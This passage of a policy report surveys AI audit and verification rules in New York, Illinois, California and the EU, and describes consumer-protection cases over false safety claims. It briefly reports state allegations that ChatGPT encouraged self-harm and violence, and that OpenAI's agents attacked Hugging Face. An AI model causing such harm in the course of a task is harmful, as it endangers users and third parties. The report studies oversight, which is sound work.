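New York also considered mandatory audits. Earlier drafts of its RAISE Act required them, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended text published by the New York State Senate requires a large developer to describe in detail how it handles a list of subjects, including the use of third parties to assess risk. A developer could write such a description whether it hired a team for three months or paid a consultant to read its slides. Enforcement begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

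Illinois also requires a large developer to disclose, with each new frontier model, the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments. The developer must provide this and other summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This format would make it easier to compare developers, but outsiders could not use the summaries to recompute a result such as a refusal rate.

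The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Signatories commit to having both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test these models.

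A signatory can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could apply often. The Code's provisions on access after release are stronger. Signatories are supposed to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need this access to test claims about dangerous abilities.

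The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary. As Desai describes it, companies agree to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Internal teams deal with the risks they find, and an independent committee of the board oversees the findings and the response. The accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what counts as independence.

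Companies have a great deal of room because they can choose between "auditors" and "evaluators". OpenAI counts its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire towards its commitments, and these are mostly for technical studies of models. Another company could presumably hire an accounting firm to check whether employees followed a release procedure. Desai also worries about what happens when a developer disputes a serious finding or tries to narrow the scope of the work. A board committee can respond properly only if it receives the assessor's finding unaltered.

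### California's rules for verifiers and auditors

California is regulating third-party verifiers before it requires any checks of frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on this in September 2026.

California's SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization". By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how to grant it and when to suspend or withdraw it. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must show their competence and submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. They may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

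Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. An early draft offered developers a strong incentive to take part. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

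The change removed much of the reason to get certified, but it was probably wise. Nobody has shown that passing an audit makes a frontier model less likely to hurt people, and the presumption would have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier. PIP held a current approval for most of the time it sold fraudulent implants. Under the final law, a court can still give weight to a good audit and ask what the auditors examined.

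AB 1405 regulates auditors more directly. From January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The term means an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports were not audits of legal compliance, so similar work would probably fall outside the definition.

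The law addresses several complaints about the field made by Desai and by Brundage and colleagues. Auditors can't evaluate their own work, so they can't assess a control they helped design. They also can't seek a job with the company while auditing it. The report must state the audit's limits, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any access the auditor lacked. Auditors must keep the supporting documents for ten years, which would let a second team recheck the conclusions much later. Employees of an audit firm can report its misconduct to the state without losing their jobs.

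The rules restrict moves from developer to auditor more than moves in the other direction. Someone who had material responsibility for a system at a developer must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before joining the company they had audited, but the final version forbids this only during the audit. An auditor can therefore give a developer a favourable report and apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues wanted waiting periods in both directions.

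Registration is also much weaker than accreditation. Applicants tell the state which standards they use and why they consider their methods reliable, and the state publishes the answers with a notice that it does not endorse them. The state can investigate complaints and remove a firm from the registry, but the law does not require it to test whether an applicant can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. Licensed accountants can meet most of the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's rules.

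### European product rules and ISO/IEC 42001

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. Before selling one, a company must complete a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, human oversight and data quality. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the company does the assessment itself. Some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body, the kind of outside organisation that TÜV Rheinland was for PIP. AI that forms part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, goes through that product's existing procedure.

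These duties were due to start in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and to 2 December 2027 for the other group of systems.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act. Under European law, regulators presume that a company meets the legal requirements covered by a harmonised standard if it follows that standard. A harmonised standard is one that European standards bodies wrote at the European Commission's request and whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's *Official Journal*. European bodies adopted the text of ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026, which made it a European standard but not a harmonised one under the AI Act.

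A company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001 and still sell a product that breaks the AI Act. Under the standard, an organisation manages risks in light of its own objectives and chooses which of its activities to include. The Act requires a quality management system that keeps each high-risk product within the law and protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whatever the company's objectives are.

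European standards bodies are therefore writing a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that the Act requires. The draft went out for public comment in October 2025. Following it gives a company no presumption of conformity. The finished standard will give one only after the Commission publishes its reference, and only for the Act's rules on quality management. The company would still have to show that its product is accurate enough.

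### When a safety claim is false

A developer that never hires an auditor can still face legal action over what it advertises. In the clearest example so far, Texas reached a settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 (a hallucination is a statement that the software invents). The attorney general alleged that the figure was likely inaccurate and may have misled hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no fine.

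Under the settlement, whenever Pieces advertises such a measurement, it must disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. It can instead hire an independent auditor to measure the product's performance, but its advertising must then be consistent with the auditor's findings. The terms last five years.

Disclosure is harder than it sounds because it would expose most of the weak points in a figure like this. Readers could see what counted as a "severe" hallucination, who decided, and how many summaries the company checked. A company that had checked only 3,000 independent summaries and found no severe errors could support a rate of about 1 in 1,000, so its disclosed method would contradict its advertisement. The auditor option is better where the evidence includes patients' records, which Pieces could not publish. But it depends more on the auditor's honesty, since the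 hospitals would see less of how the figure was produced.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, similarly requires companies nationwide to have evidence for an objective claim when they make it. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent tests on general text had found an accuracy of 53%, little better than chance, and that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Even if the 98% figure was accurate for academic writing, it could have misled someone checking a blog post. The FTC has also acted against IntelliVision, which claimed without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software was free of racial and gender bias.

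Both cases involved claims specific enough to test. Several American states are now challenging a much vaguer one. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, and TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that they accuse it of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety. The Associated Press' *States Sue OpenAI, Saying its Popular Chatbot is Hurting Children* (2026) lists the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

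Eight states have recently sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. They allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm and violence while OpenAI told the public it was safe. Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Iowa and Nebraska also cite the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The states want financial penalties and clearer warnings, and Arkansas also wants the court to halt some testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. OpenAI has defended its safety measures and pointed to its parental controls. The states have not yet proved their allegations.

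Consumer law may cover claims that no evaluation could verify. A technical checker can hardly test a statement as vague as "ChatGPT is safe", but a court can ask what an ordinary parent would have understood by it and whether that was misleading. But it may also lead companies to publish less. A developer worried about legal liability for its figures may prefer a general assurance to a refusal rate with its method attached, although the Texas settlement suggests that a figure with an honest explanation is fairly safe to publish.

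### How New York City's audit law worked

New York City has the most experience with compulsory algorithm audits, and that experience has been discouraging. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

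For the audit, the auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool picks 40% of men and 20% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.5. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

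For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs does. A company that has a manager glance at the software's ranking could conclude that it needs no audit. An employer whose audit came out badly might risk a small fine rather than publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court. Outsiders could not tell either kind of employer from one that used no such tool.

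The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer protection department had waited for complaints and received two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of the test calls never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

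Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so a system that depended on their complaints was unlikely to catch many violations. Relying on complaints from chatbot users would have the same problem, because they can't see whether the developer followed a safety framework. Enforcement is easier in Illinois in one respect, because the attorney general will notice if a company fails to publish its annual audit report. The Act's revenue and computing thresholds cover only a handful of companies, all well known. Judging the quality of a published report will take people who can read it critically, and the Act does not require the state to repeat any of the auditor's work.
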